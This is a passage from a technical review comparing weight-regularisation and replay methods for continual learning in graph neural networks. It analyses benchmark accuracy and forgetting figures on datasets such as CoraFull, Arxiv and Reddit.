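With GAT, EWC forgot more than GEM but still had higher final accuracy, because its accuracy just after learning each task was higher, averaging about 93% compared with about 88% for GEM.

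GEM's memory held every CoraFull training node. Training directly on all those nodes would be joint training, which reached 91.9%. GEM uses them only to block harmful steps, which seems to have interfered with learning new tasks. EWC therefore outperformed GEM's way of using stored data on CoraFull, but this is little evidence about ordinary replay, which trains on the stored data.

GEM also stored every training node of PPI, a dataset of interacting proteins, and again scored lower than EWC when the GNN was GAT or GCN. On Amazon Computers and Reddit, where GEM stored only 100 and 1,000 nodes respectively, it scored higher than EWC with all three GNNs, although the margin with GAT on Reddit was only 0.3 points. TWP beat GEM in all twelve combinations of GNN and dataset, but by less than a point in eight.

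### The same methods on one benchmark

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues ran both families on the same two-class tasks with the same two-layer GCN. Without inter-task edges, the AP was:

| | CoraFull | Arxiv | Reddit | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 58.0 | 61.7 | 73.6 | 67.6 |
| EWC | 78.9 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| MAS | 93.0 | 88.4 | 98.6 | 91.2 |
| TWP | 92.2 | 86.0 | 87.4 | 90.3 |
| LwF | 56.1 | 84.2 | 80.9 | 66.5 |
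| GEM | 91.6 | 87.3 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| ER-GNN | 90.6 | 86.7 | 98.9 | 89.0 |
| Joint training | 95.2 | 90.3 | 99.4 | 91.8 |

MAS, which stores no old data, beat ER-GNN by about two points on three of the four datasets and trailed it by 0.3 points on Reddit. It came within 2.2 points of joint training on all four. On this evidence, weight regularisation is at least as good as replay when the model is told the task, provided the importance scores are good.

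Whether the model is told the task matters a lot. EWC and MAS add the same kind of penalty and differ only in how they score the weights, yet MAS was 14 points ahead on CoraFull. Liu and Chang's point about confident predictions would explain MAS's lead, but they tested on images rather than graphs.

The ranking also depends on the GNN. According to the *Appendix* by Zhang, Song and Tao, the Arxiv experiment gave these APs with three different networks:

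| Arxiv | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 61.7 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| EWC | 78.8 | 75.1 | 63.2 |
| MAS | 88.4 | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| TWP | 86.0 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
| GEM | 87.3 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| ER-GNN | 86.7 | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| Joint training | 90.3 | 88.8 | 88.9 |

MAS beat ER-GNN by 1.7 points with GCN but trailed it by 7.9 with GAT. EWC with GAT forgot nothing (AF of +0.1), but its penalty achieved this by restricting learning. The model averaged only about 75% on each task just after learning it, against about 90% for the bare GAT. With GIN, EWC forgot 21.5 points and finished below the bare model. ER-GNN and TWP were much steadier, each varying by less than three points across the three networks.

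### Keeping the edges between tasks

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the inter-task edges included and only the old labels unavailable. The next table shows how many points of AP each method gained or lost compared with the run without those edges.

| | CoraFull | Arxiv | Reddit | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | +2.9 | −4.0 | −6.2 | −7.2 |
| EWC | −5.0 | −11.2 | +1.1 | −16.5 |
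| MAS | +0.6 | +0.1 | −2.7 | −12.9 |
| TWP | −1.9 | +1.1 | +3.8 | −2.1 |
| LwF | +5.2 | −0.4 | +0.9 | +4.9 |
| GEM | +0.2 | −8.6 | −14.5 | −7.2 |
| ER-GNN | +0.3 | +0.5 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| Joint training | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −4.2 |

On Products, EWC fell from 90.1% to 73.6% while ER-GNN stayed at 89%. ER-GNN was the most stable method overall, but methods that store data were not consistently more stable than those that don't. GEM also stores old nodes, yet it lost 14.5 points on Reddit, while TWP never lost more than 2.1 points without storing any.

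Besides structural shift and the leak of old information into new tasks, Zhang and colleagues note that the edges give nodes at the boundary between tasks more neighbours, which can help or hurt depending on the dataset. Joint training isolates this effect because the model is trained on the final graph from the start. Joint training lost 4.2 points on Products, so part of the drop on that dataset would occur even without continual learning.

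ER-GNN's stability is a little surprising, because it stores nodes without their edges, so replay gives the network no information about their new neighbourhoods. Replaying isolated nodes may improve stability by training the network to rely more on a node's own features, which new edges do not change.

EWC and MAS both dropped sharply on Products when the edges were included, MAS because it learned the tasks less well and EWC because it forgot them. With the edges, MAS had an AF of only −0.2 but averaged about 78% on each task just after learning it, compared with 92% without them. EWC averaged about 98% just after learning, up from 91%, and then forgot 25.2 points. A hyperparameter search that chose a strong penalty for MAS and a weak one for EWC would produce this pattern, but it wouldn't explain why EWC learned new tasks better than the bare model, which has no penalty and averaged about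 91%. Some of EWC's 16.5-point loss may therefore come from the particular runs and not from the edges.

### Newer figures, and the choice of stored nodes

A revised version of the survey by Yuan and colleagues, which covers methods up to 2025, reran ten methods on two-class tasks without inter-task edges. The replay methods could store 50 nodes per class on CoraFull and Citeseer and 100 on the larger graphs. With a two-layer GCN, the AP was:

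| | CoraFull | Citeseer | Arxiv | Reddit | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 51.8 | 68.8 | 73.5 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| TWP | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.5 | | |
| ER-GNN, mean of feature | 91.9 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| ER-GNN, coverage maximisation | 94.7 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 99.3 | 91.6 |
| SSM | 91.1 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 98.8 | 87.1 |
| CaT | 92.5 | 71.8 | 66.3 | 98.2 | 92.0 |
| PUMA | 90.9 | 64.7 | 73.1 | 98.3 | |
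| PDGNN | 94.3 | 83.5 | 88.8 | 99.0 | 92.9 |

The gaps are runs that exhausted the memory of the graphics card.

The rule for choosing which nodes to replay mattered more than the choice between replay and regularisation. On Reddit, ER-GNN scored 99.3% with coverage maximisation and 49.5% with mean of feature, while EWC scored 61.3%. With mean of feature, the network averaged over 99% on each task just after learning it, then fell to roughly chance on the old ones. SGC gave nearly the same result, with 99.3% for coverage maximisation and 46.3% for mean of feature.

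Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of diversity, because mean of feature picks only nodes close to the centre of their class. This fits Choi and colleagues' pictures of Citeseer, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation. The network should still learn something from a hundred typical nodes per class, and the bare model in the 2022 benchmark reached 73.6% on Reddit with no stored nodes. In Zhou and Cao's own experiments, the two rules were less than a point apart. A fault in the code, or features on a scale that suits only one of the rules, could also produce a gap this large.

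On CoraFull the two rules differ by only 2.8 points, probably because the buffer is large relative to the training data. CoraFull has about 283 papers per class, of which 60% are for training, so a buffer of 50 per class holds nearly a third of the training data, and all of it for the smallest classes. On Reddit, 100 nodes are about 3% of a class's training data, and on Products about 0.3%, so the choice of nodes matters much more there. CoraFull scores with this buffer are weak evidence of how replay works when storage is tight.

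ER-GNN with coverage maximisation is the simplest replay method apart from its selection rule. It stores nodes without any neighbours, yet it beat SSM on all five datasets and came within 1.3 points of PDGNN on each. SSM had to use most of its budget for neighbours and used only a tenth for the central nodes. When the model has only two classes to choose between, a node's own features appear to provide most of the information replay needs, and the neighbourhoods that later methods store appear to add little.

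The accuracy of CaT and PUMA, the two methods that condense each task into a synthetic graph, depended heavily on which GNN was used. On Arxiv, CaT scored 66.3% with GCN and 89.7% with SGC, while PUMA scored 73.1% and 89.8%. Forgetting was small in all four runs, but CaT with GCN averaged only about 71% on a task just after learning it, probably because condensation had lost too much detail.

Weight regularisation looks worse in this survey than in the 2022 benchmark, partly because Yuan and colleagues left out MAS, the strongest weight penalty in the earlier comparison. SSRM scored 91.7% on CoraFull, but it needs a sample of old nodes. TWP did best among the methods that store only weights and importance scores. With SGC on Arxiv, it scored 88.4%, about the same as ER-GNN with coverage maximisation (88.3%).

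A few cells in the survey's tables look like copying errors. TWP's result for Arxiv with GCN (82.5 ± 0.9, with an AF of −11.8 ± 0.9) is identical to its result for CoraFull with SGC, and it is unclear which is right. With SGC, PDGNN has the same result on Arxiv and Reddit (88.8 ± 0.4, with an AF of −1.1 ± 0.6). The Reddit entry is probably wrong, since PDGNN scored 99.0% there with GCN and every other replay method apart from mean of feature scored above 90%.

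The most recent figures for replay with the task given come from a 2026 paper by Lim and colleagues, which gives CaT the true task of each test graph as a reference point for their own method. CaT scored 94.3% on Arxiv and 95.8% on CoraFull. The Arxiv score doesn't show that replay has overtaken joint training, which reached 90.3% in the 2022 benchmark, because the experiments differ in set-up. Zhang and colleagues also average accuracy over classes, so a class of 29 papers counts as much as one of 27,000, which usually lowers the score.

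### Why EWC scores 87, 79 and 52 on the same dataset

Three of these studies tested EWC on CoraFull with the task tag, and their results differ by up to 35 points. The last column shows the accuracy just after learning each task, calculated from AP and AF.

| | Tasks | GNN | Penalty strength | AP | AF | Initial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 9 of 5 classes | GAT | 10,000 | 86.9 | −6.4 | 92.6 |
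| Zhang and colleagues | 35 of 2 classes | GCN | best of 1 to 1,000,000 | 78.9 | −15.5 | 94.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 35 of 2 classes | GCN | best of 100 to 10,000 | 51.8 | −42.8 | 93.4 |

EWC learned new tasks about equally well in all three studies, so the whole difference is forgetting.

The obvious difference between the first two rows is the length of the stream. The first task is followed by 34 others in the 2022 benchmark and by only eight in the earlier study. The fall from 86.9% to 78.9% understates the difference in performance, because guessing gives 20% with the earlier study's five classes and 50% with the benchmark's two. EWC closed 88% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training in the earlier study and 56% in the benchmark. The choice of GNN explains less. Liu and colleagues got 84.5% with a GCN, although their GIN result was 68.9% with a standard deviation of 11.7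 points, so EWC's results can vary widely on some networks.

The second and third rows have the same tasks, the same kind of network and largely the same code, since Yuan and colleagues built their experiments on the 2022 benchmark. The penalty strength is the most likely cause of the 27-point difference. Zhang and colleagues tried 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, while Yuan and colleagues stopped at 10,000. In the survey, the model trained with EWC forgot 42.8 points, more than the 38.4 that the bare model forgot in the benchmark, so the penalty had almost no effect. The best strength may have been 1,000,000, which Yuan and colleagues did not test. Training time could also contribute, since Zhang and colleagues point out that more training steps on each task mean more forgetting of the earlier ones.

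A strength of 10,000 was enough for Liu and colleagues, but this number is meaningful only relative to the importance scores it multiplies. Yin and colleagues note that implementations of EWC compute these scores in different ways, which in van de Ven's image experiments could change the strength needed by orders of magnitude. The network may also be less confident after learning tasks with five classes than tasks with two, which would make the scores larger and give the same strength a greater effect.

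This sensitivity is a practical problem that the benchmark results mostly don't show. Zhang and colleagues choose the strength by its results on validation nodes, and finding the value with the best final AP requires labelled validation nodes from every old task, the kind of data EWC is supposed to do without. Someone training on a real stream would have to choose the strength early and keep it. Replay is also sensitive to its settings, as the 50-point gap between selection rules on Reddit shows, but a learner with a buffer can at least hold back a few stored nodes to check its performance on the old tasks.

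## Benchmark experiments in which the model must tell all classes apart

Removing the task tag reverses the ranking of experience replay and weight regularisation. When the model had the tag, the regularisation method MAS came within 2.2 points of joint training on all four datasets of the 2022 benchmark. On the same tasks without the tag, MAS scored 12.3% on CoraFull and 4.9% on Arxiv, while joint training reached 80.6% and 46.4%.

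### The score of a model that knows only its last task

A score of 4.9% on Arxiv is about twice the 2.5% expected from guessing among its 40 classes. A more useful baseline is $1/T$, the score of a model that classifies the last of $T$ tasks perfectly and gets everything else wrong. This is 2.9% on CoraFull (35 tasks), 4.3% on Products (23), 5% on Arxiv and Reddit (20 each) and 33% on Cora and Citeseer (three each). A method can score below this baseline by learning the last task imperfectly. LwF's 2.0% on CoraFull is what a model would score if it got 70% of the last task right and nothing else.

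Multiplying AP by $T$ gives the equivalent number of perfectly remembered tasks. On Arxiv, which has 20 tasks, joint training's AP of 46.4% is equivalent to about nine perfectly remembered tasks, and MAS's 4.9% to about one.

AF is harder to interpret here than with the tag. The model chooses between two classes when it is first tested on task 1 of CoraFull and among 70 at the end, so even a model that forgot nothing would lose some accuracy on task 1. The accuracy just after learning a task can also make a model look better than it is. A model that always picks one of the two newest classes does very well on each task while it is new, but its final score is low because it gets all the earlier tasks wrong.

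### The 2022 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues ran the same methods as before, with the same two-layer GCN. The table gives AP without inter-task edges.

| | CoraFull | Arxiv | Reddit | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last task only (1/T) | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Bare model | 2.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| EWC | 15.2 | 4.9 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| MAS | 12.3 | 4.9 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| TWP | 20.9 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 3.0 |
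| LwF | 2.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| GEM | 7.9 | 4.8 | 28.4 | 5.5 |
| ER-GNN | 3.0 | 30.3 | 88.5 | 24.5 |
| Joint training | 80.6 | 46.4 | 99.3 | 71.5 |

On Arxiv, all four methods without a replay buffer scored exactly the same as the bare model. They retained only the last task, with average forgetting (AF) between −87 and −89. ER-GNN scored 30.3%, equivalent to classifying about six tasks perfectly and failing the rest. This closed 61% of the gap between the bare model and joint training, though its AF was still −54.0. On Reddit, ER-GNN scored 88.5% with an AF of −10.8, while EWC scored 10.6%, equivalent to about two tasks classified perfectly.

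On Reddit, MAS's penalty reduced forgetting mostly by preventing learning. Its AF was −35.2, against −92.9 for EWC, but its AP of 13.1% implies that it averaged only about 47% on each task just after learning it, compared with about 95% for the bare model.

Storing data did not guarantee a high score. GEM, which uses its buffer only to block harmful training steps, scored close to the lower bound on Arxiv and Products and beat the regularisers only on Reddit.

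Zhang and colleagues also plotted the full performance matrices for CoraFull. The bare model learned each new task well but forgot it abruptly when the next one arrived. Under MAS, TWP and GEM, the model learned each task less well and forgot it gradually. On several datasets, methods that ended with about the same performance as the bare model had outperformed it earlier in the stream. Weight penalties therefore seem to delay forgetting, but their benefit is gone by the end of a stream of 20 or 35 tasks.

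### Why replay failed on CoraFull

CoraFull is the exception in the table. ER-GNN scored 3.0%, within error of the bare model, while TWP scored 20.9%, EWC 15.2% and MAS 12.3%. TWP's score is equivalent to getting about seven of the 35 tasks entirely right. It is the best result for a weight penalty in the table, but still 60 points below joint training.

Replay can do far better on these tasks. Yuan and colleagues ran ER-GNN on the same 35 pairs of classes, with a GCN and code built on the 2022 benchmark, and stored 50 nodes per class. ER-GNN scored 74.0% when the stored nodes were chosen by coverage maximisation and 60.2% when they were chosen by mean of feature. Even the lower score was 57 points above the 2022 result, so the selection rule alone cannot explain the poor 2022 result.

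A smaller buffer is the most likely cause, although the benchmark's main text gives no buffer size for ER-GNN. The survey's buffer held nearly a third of CoraFull's training papers. Each CoraFull paper has 8,710 features, compared with 128 in Arxiv and 602 in Reddit. With only a few stored papers per class, a network could learn to recognise those papers by their rare words without learning anything about the rest of the class. ER-GNN scored 90.6% in the benchmark with the task tag, so the stored papers were enough to tell two classes apart but not to tell them from the other 68.

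Choi and colleagues also found that replay weakens as the buffer shrinks. When they reduced the buffer's share of the training set, ER-GNN's AP fell sharply, while that of their own method, DSLR, fell only moderately. On Arxiv, with a buffer of 3,000 nodes, ER-GNN scored 37.2% with mean of feature and 46.8% with coverage maximisation. DSLR's diversity rule scored 48.5% without the method's edge editing. The rule for choosing which nodes to store matters even more on Reddit, where Yuan and colleagues measured 85.7% for coverage maximisation and 9.8% for mean of feature.

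Buffer size does not explain every difference between the studies. ER-GNN scored 30.3% on Arxiv in 2022 but only 17.1% in the newer survey, even with the better rule and 100 nodes per class.

### Current figures

The revised survey by Yuan and colleagues gives these results for CoraFull, again with a GCN and without inter-task edges. The last column is the accuracy just after learning each task, calculated from AP and AF.

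| CoraFull | AP | AF | Initial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 15.4 | −82.1 | 95.2 |
| TWP | 2.8 | −93.6 | 93.7 |
| ER-GNN, mean of feature | 60.2 | −32.6 | 91.9 |
| ER-GNN, coverage maximisation | 74.0 | −18.3 | 91.8 |
| SSM | 67.0 | −26.3 | 92.5 |
| CaT | 76.3 | −5.9 | 82.0 |
| PUMA | 72.2 | −6.0 | 78.0 |
| PDGNN | 81.1 | −4.6 | 85.6 |

EWC has the highest initial accuracy, 95.2%, and nearly the lowest AP. Joint training reached 80.6% on all 70 classes, and EWC can exceed this only because it rarely predicts an old class. The replay methods with the highest AP have lower initial accuracy because they still predict old classes.

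The next table gives AP on the other datasets, with a second column for Arxiv where SGC replaces the GCN. Values are missing where the experiment ran out of GPU memory.

| | Citeseer | Arxiv | Arxiv (SGC) | Reddit | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 31.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| TWP | 31.4 | | 4.9 | | |
| ER-GNN, mean of feature | 38.3 | 10.5 | 15.9 | 9.8 | 19.1 |
| ER-GNN, coverage maximisation | 57.2 | 17.1 | 39.0 | 85.7 | 59.9 |
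| SSM | 43.5 | 15.4 | 34.2 | 82.7 | 53.2 |
| CaT | 73.7 | 22.5 | 49.5 | 97.4 | 60.0 |
| PUMA | 34.4 | 22.6 | 49.2 | 97.4 | |
| PDGNN | 75.6 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 97.6 | 75.8 |

EWC and TWP are at or near the floor on every dataset in this table, including Citeseer, which has only three tasks.

With the task tag, storing neighbourhoods appeared to add little. Without it, PDGNN leads ER-GNN with coverage maximisation by 7 points on CoraFull, 12 on Reddit and 36 on Arxiv. A paper's own words may be enough to decide between two subjects but apparently not among 40, where it helps to replay a node with information from its whole neighbourhood. PDGNN also uses its own decoupled network, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of storing neighbourhoods. When ER-GNN runs on SGC, which is similar to that network, the gap on Arxiv narrows from 36 points to 14. SSM, which also stores neighbours,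 scored below coverage maximisation on every dataset, both with and without the tag.

On Arxiv, the choice of GNN changed the accuracy of several replay methods by more than 20 points but made no difference to EWC. CaT scored 22.5% with the GCN and 49.5% with SGC. Its AF with the GCN was only −9.2, but it averaged about 31% on each task just after learning it, so it had little accuracy to lose.

The survey's AF of −37.5 for PDGNN with the GCN on Products must be wrong, because together with the AP of 75.8% it would imply an initial accuracy of about 112%. SSM has the same AF on Products, so this is probably a copying error. With SGC, PDGNN's AF on Products is −5.8.

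TWP's 2.8% on CoraFull is also far below the 20.9% in the 2022 benchmark. Yuan and colleagues tried three strengths between 100 and 10,000 for each of TWP's two penalties, and a different strength may have worked better in the 2022 benchmark.

### What happens to the output scores

To see how the weight penalties fail, Yuan and colleagues trained models on five tasks of CoraFull and then plotted the output scores for nodes from the first task. These nodes can be classified correctly only if one of the first two classes has the highest score. Under EWC and TWP, the scores for both classes were close to zero, and those for later classes were much higher.

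In the physics and biology example, a physics paper kept its physics score of 5 while its biology score rose to 7. In the plots, the old class's score also falls. Training on a biology paper with the classification loss raises the biology score and lowers the scores of all other classes, including physics. Over thousands of steps the physics score drops, and the training data has no physics papers to raise it again.

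Yuan and colleagues suggest that EWC and TWP fail because they penalise changes to all the weights, including those of the output layer, although this layer gains new classes with every task. SSRM instead penalises changes in the hidden representations and leaves the output layer free to adapt. It kept the scores for the first two classes high and reached 76.5% on CoraFull.

The contrast with SSRM is weak evidence for this explanation, because SSRM uses a sample of old nodes. Its scores are also close to those of ER-GNN with coverage maximisation, at 16.2% against 17.1% on Arxiv and 80.7% against 85.7% on Reddit. The simplest reading is that the stored nodes kept the old scores high.

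Removing the penalty from the output layer would probably make things worse, since the physics weights could then fall even faster. Keeping it does not solve the problem either, because it barely restricts the weights for new classes.

### Shorter streams and a fixed graph

Ko and colleagues built their class-incremental tasks differently. The whole graph is present from the start, and Arxiv is split into eight tasks and Products into nine, with five classes per task. They also used MAG, a citation network of 736,389 papers, split into 128 two-class tasks. The network is a three-layer GCN. The table gives AP. ContinualGNN, which Ko and colleagues abbreviate to CGNN, combines replay with a weight penalty.

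| | Cora | Citeseer | Arxiv | Products | MAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last task only (1/T) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Bare model | 54.1 | 44.7 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| EWC | 56.7 | 45.2 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 2.7 |
| MAS | 74.1 | 56.0 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 0.8 |
| TWP | 56.4 | 45.0 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| GEM | 61.8 | 48.2 | 60.7 | 29.0 | |
| ER-GNN | 60.9 | 45.7 | 54.1 | 42.5 | 17.0 |
| CaT | 22.4 | 19.1 | 47.1 | 9.7 | 16.9 |
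| ContinualGNN | 72.3 | 53.1 | 47.7 | | 16.0 |
| Joint training | 80.0 | 55.6 | 65.4 | 67.4 | 19.0 |

The pattern was the same on the three large graphs. The weight penalties stayed close to the lower bound, even with only eight tasks, and ER-GNN scored far above it. On MAG, ER-GNN came within two points of joint training, but joint training reached only 19.0%.

MAS beat every replay method on the two small graphs and matched joint training on one of them, Citeseer. Its AF on Citeseer was −28.3, against −51.8 for ER-GNN and −55.0 for the bare model. The replay buffer for Citeseer held only 12 nodes, or two per class, compared with 2,000 nodes, or about 50 per class, on Arxiv, so replay had very little data to work with. The bare model also scored well above the floor on both small graphs, so the streams were too short, or the training too brief, for it to forget everything.

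CaT scored below the bare model on Cora and Citeseer. It learns even the newest task only from condensed nodes, and two synthetic nodes per class give it very little training data. Its 9.7% on Products is harder to explain, because the buffer there could hold 25,000 nodes and CaT scored 60.0% on the same graph in the survey.

GEM's 60.7% on Arxiv is the highest in the column, but in 2022 it scored 4.8% on a longer stream from the same network. Ko and colleagues ran GEM with a margin, which favours steps that lower the loss on old tasks over steps that only avoid raising it. This may have made GEM behave more like ordinary replay.

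In Ko and colleagues' node classification experiments, replay ranked significantly higher than weight regularisation in every setting except the task-incremental one. They attribute this to training on old nodes, which reduces the shift in the mix of classes from task to task. They left out CaT, a replay method, because it performed poorly with small buffers, so replay as a whole looks somewhat better than it was.

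Choi and colleagues' results on Arxiv do not fit the pattern. They split the 15 largest classes into five tasks of three and used a GAT on a graph that grows from task to task. EWC scored 45.7% (AF −30.9), well above the 20% floor and ahead of ER-GNN with mean of feature, which scored 37.2%. The shorter stream cannot fully explain EWC's score, since EWC scored 12.3% on Ko and colleagues' eight tasks and 11.0% on Yin and colleagues' six. EWC's standard deviation was 6.5 points, and ER-GNN with coverage maximisation scored 46.8%, so the result is best read as a tie between EWC and a well-chosen buffer. On Reddit, with eight tasks of five classes, EWC scored 20.6% and ER-GNN 33.6%.

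### Could a weight penalty be rescued?

Changing the output layer is, in principle, the most promising fix. If a method could infer the task of each test node perfectly, its class-incremental score would equal its task-incremental score. For MAS on CoraFull, that would raise the score from 12.3% to 93.0%. TPP, which stores no old nodes, infers the task and scored 93.1% on CoraFull in the survey. None of the benchmark tables includes results for EWC, MAS or TWP with inferred tasks. Combining them would also require assuming that each test graph contains only one task.

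Better tuning of the weight penalties seems to help very little in this setting. Stronger penalties probably helped EWC a great deal on CoraFull when the model had the tag, but without it EWC scored almost the same in the 2022 benchmark (15.2%) and the survey (15.4%). MAS greatly reduced forgetting on Reddit, but its penalty was so strong that the model learned less than half of each new task. On Arxiv, no weight penalty in the 2022 benchmark scored above the floor at any strength that Zhang and colleagues tried.

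Several studies have tested a penalty combined with replay. ContinualGNN stores nodes whose representations have shifted a lot and nodes that represent their class, and adds a penalty on the weights. In the experiments of Ko and colleagues, it scored between the best weight penalty and ER-GNN on Cora, Citeseer and Arxiv, and one point below ER-GNN on MAG. It avoided the collapse of MAS on the large graphs and the near-collapse of replay with a buffer of 12 nodes, but it ran out of memory on Products.

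Choi and colleagues compared the same hybrid with ER-GNN using larger buffers, about 5% of the training nodes. ER-GNN led by 6.5 points on Cora, 4.9 on Citeseer and 1.1 on Amazon Computers. The hybrid led by 11.7 points on Arxiv, where ER-GNN used its weaker selection rule, but ran out of memory on Reddit. SSRM, a penalty that uses a buffer, also had mixed results. In the survey, it beat ER-GNN with coverage maximisation by 2.5 points on CoraFull and 7.1 on Citeseer, but lost by 0.9 on Arxiv and 5.0 on Reddit.

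Adding a penalty to replay may therefore be worthwhile when the buffer is very small. With a reasonable buffer, the choice of nodes and of what to store about each one has a larger and more consistent effect than the penalty. These experiments compare whole methods, so an experiment that kept the buffer fixed and switched only the penalty on and off would be more informative.

### How replay can beat joint training on Arxiv

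PDGNN scored 52.7% on Arxiv in the survey, higher than the 46.4% that joint training scored in the 2022 benchmark. CaT and PUMA also scored above 46.4% when they used SGC. Joint training is therefore not a true upper limit.

Class imbalance is probably part of the explanation. Choi and colleagues note that the 15 largest classes of Arxiv cover more than 80% of its papers. The other 25 classes still count for more than half of the benchmark's score, because the benchmark averages accuracy over classes. Joint training on all the papers mostly favours the large classes, while a buffer with an equal number of nodes per class represents the small ones equally.

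Suppose class A has 900 papers and class B has 100, and a certain word occurs in 30% of A's papers and 80% of B's. Of the papers with the word, 270 belong to A and 80 to B, so a joint model, trained on all the papers, labels them A. It also labels the papers without the word A. Its accuracy is 90% over all papers but 50% averaged over the two classes. In a stored set of 100 papers from each class, the word occurs in 30 papers from A and 80 from B, so a model trained on that set labels papers with the word B and the rest A. Its accuracy is only 71% over all papers but 75% averaged over the classes. A joint model that gave more weight to small classes would learn the same rule.

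The two figures also come from different experiments. Zhang and colleagues jointly trained a GCN, not PDGNN, and Yuan and colleagues report no joint-training score for their own networks. Training length may matter too, since a continual learner on Arxiv goes through 20 rounds of training and a joint model through one. Ko and colleagues used the same network for every method, and in their experiments joint training reached 65.4% on Arxiv and no replay method beat it.

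### What fixed two-class tasks cannot show

Two-class tasks give the longest streams, so Zhang and colleagues tested weight penalties in the hardest case. Testing the same network on the same dataset with several task sizes would show how quickly performance with the penalties recovers as the stream gets shorter. The three sets of Arxiv results here cannot show this because they differ in too many other ways.

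The order of the classes is fixed too, and the reported standard deviations come from repeated runs on that one order. A different order would change which subjects share a task, and a task of two similar subjects is harder to learn and leads the network to learn different features than a task of two unrelated ones. It would also change the last task, from which a method at the floor gets its whole score. Even with the same order, TWP's two results on CoraFull differ by 18 points.

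Perhaps the most important limitation is that old classes never return, so no new physics papers arrive after task 1. Zhang and colleagues left out returning classes as too easy, but in a real citation network, new physics papers keep appearing after the first biology paper. Training on them adjusts the physics and biology scores relative to each other. Returning classes would supply old-class examples without a replay buffer, so they would probably help EWC and MAS more than replay methods, which already have such examples.

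## Experiments on whole graphs, links and nodes with several labels

In the benchmarks so far, a GNN assigns each node to one class. GNNs also classify whole graphs, such as molecules, and predict links between nodes. A stored molecule includes all its atoms and bonds, so a buffer of molecules has no missing neighbourhoods. New molecules don't attach to old ones either, so there are no inter-task edges and no structural shift. Replay should therefore do at least as well on whole graphs as on nodes.

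### Whole graphs without the task tag

Carta, Cossu and colleagues (2021), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks*, tested forgetting on three datasets. Two of them, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs), are image datasets converted to graphs, in which each node is a patch of similar pixels and edges join nearby patches. Both have five tasks of two classes each. The third, OGBG-PPA, contains networks of associated proteins, and the model predicts which of 37 groups of species a network comes from. Its first task has 17 classes and the other four have five each.

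Carta and colleagues also trained a network that ignores the edges, processing each node separately and averaging the results. The replay buffer held 1,000 graphs. The table gives AP.

| | MNIST | CIFAR10 | OGBG-PPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN, fine-tuning | 19.2 | 17.1 | 14.5 |
| GNN, EWC | 19.0 | 17.1 | 14.2 |
| GNN, LwF | 32.6 | 24.1 | 18.5 |
| GNN, replay | 79.5 | 39.6 | 56.3 |
| GNN, replay and structure penalty | 81.4 | 46.6 | 57.3 |
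| Structure-blind, EWC | 19.4 | 17.5 | 13.9 |
| Structure-blind, replay | 86.1 | 42.9 | 56.0 |

EWC never exceeded the 20% floor for five tasks. LwF did a little better, but it forgot far more with most of the settings Carta and colleagues tried than with the best one.

The structure-blind network did as well as the GNN or better, although GNNs beat such networks when trained on all the classes at once. Carta and colleagues suggest that a task with few classes is so easy that the GNN separates them by node features alone and learns little about structure, so they added a penalty meant to make the GNN preserve structural information. With replay, the penalty added 7.1 points on CIFAR10, 1.9 on MNIST and 0.9 on OGBG-PPA. Standard deviations were between 2 and 4 points, so only the CIFAR10 gain is clear. Without replay, the penalty added less than a point, and they did not combine it with EWC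 or LwF.

The journal version, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Graph Networks* (2022), describes replay as an approximate upper bound for the other methods, since with a large enough buffer it amounts to joint training.

A later review, *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025), criticises the study for covering only three datasets and three strategies, none of them designed for graphs. But EWC also fails in larger benchmarks. On graph MNIST, Ko and colleagues measured 19.3% for EWC. On Aromaticity, where the model predicts how many aromatic atoms a molecule has, Zhang and colleagues measured 7.5%, close to the floor of 6.7% for 15 tasks. Joint training reached 90.0% on graph MNIST and 77.2% on Aromaticity.

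GEM failed in both benchmarks too. It scored 19.9% on MNIST and 9.3% on Aromaticity, although the latter was the highest score of any continual method on that dataset. These results are not evidence against ordinary replay, which neither team ran on whole graphs because ER-GNN is a method for nodes. Ko and colleagues' GEM stored 500 MNIST graphs, half as many as the replay method that reached 79.5%, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points.

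### Whole graphs with the task tag

Zhang and colleagues also used two sets of molecules with yes-or-no properties: SIDER, with 27 types of side effect, and Tox21, with 12 tests of toxicity. Each property is a task, and the same molecule can appear in several. The task tag makes no difference because the model has to predict each property separately. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Aromaticity column, for two-class tasks with the tag, is on a scale of 0 to 100.

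| | SIDER | Tox21 | Aromaticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 0.577 | 0.717 | 53.2 |
| EWC | 0.604 | 0.811 | 58.0 |
| MAS | 0.627 | 0.798 | 63.8 |
| TWP | 0.611 | 0.720 | 54.5 |
| LwF | 0.610 | 0.835 | 58.8 |
| GEM | 0.655 | 0.825 | 75.9 |
| Joint training | 0.692 | 0.826 | 75.4 |

EWC closed 86% of the gap between the bare model and joint training on Tox21 but only 23% on SIDER. GEM performed best on SIDER and Aromaticity, whereas MAS beat GEM on all four datasets in the node experiments with the task tag and no inter-task edges. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because SIDER has only 1,427 molecules and GEM's standard deviation on Aromaticity was 11 points.

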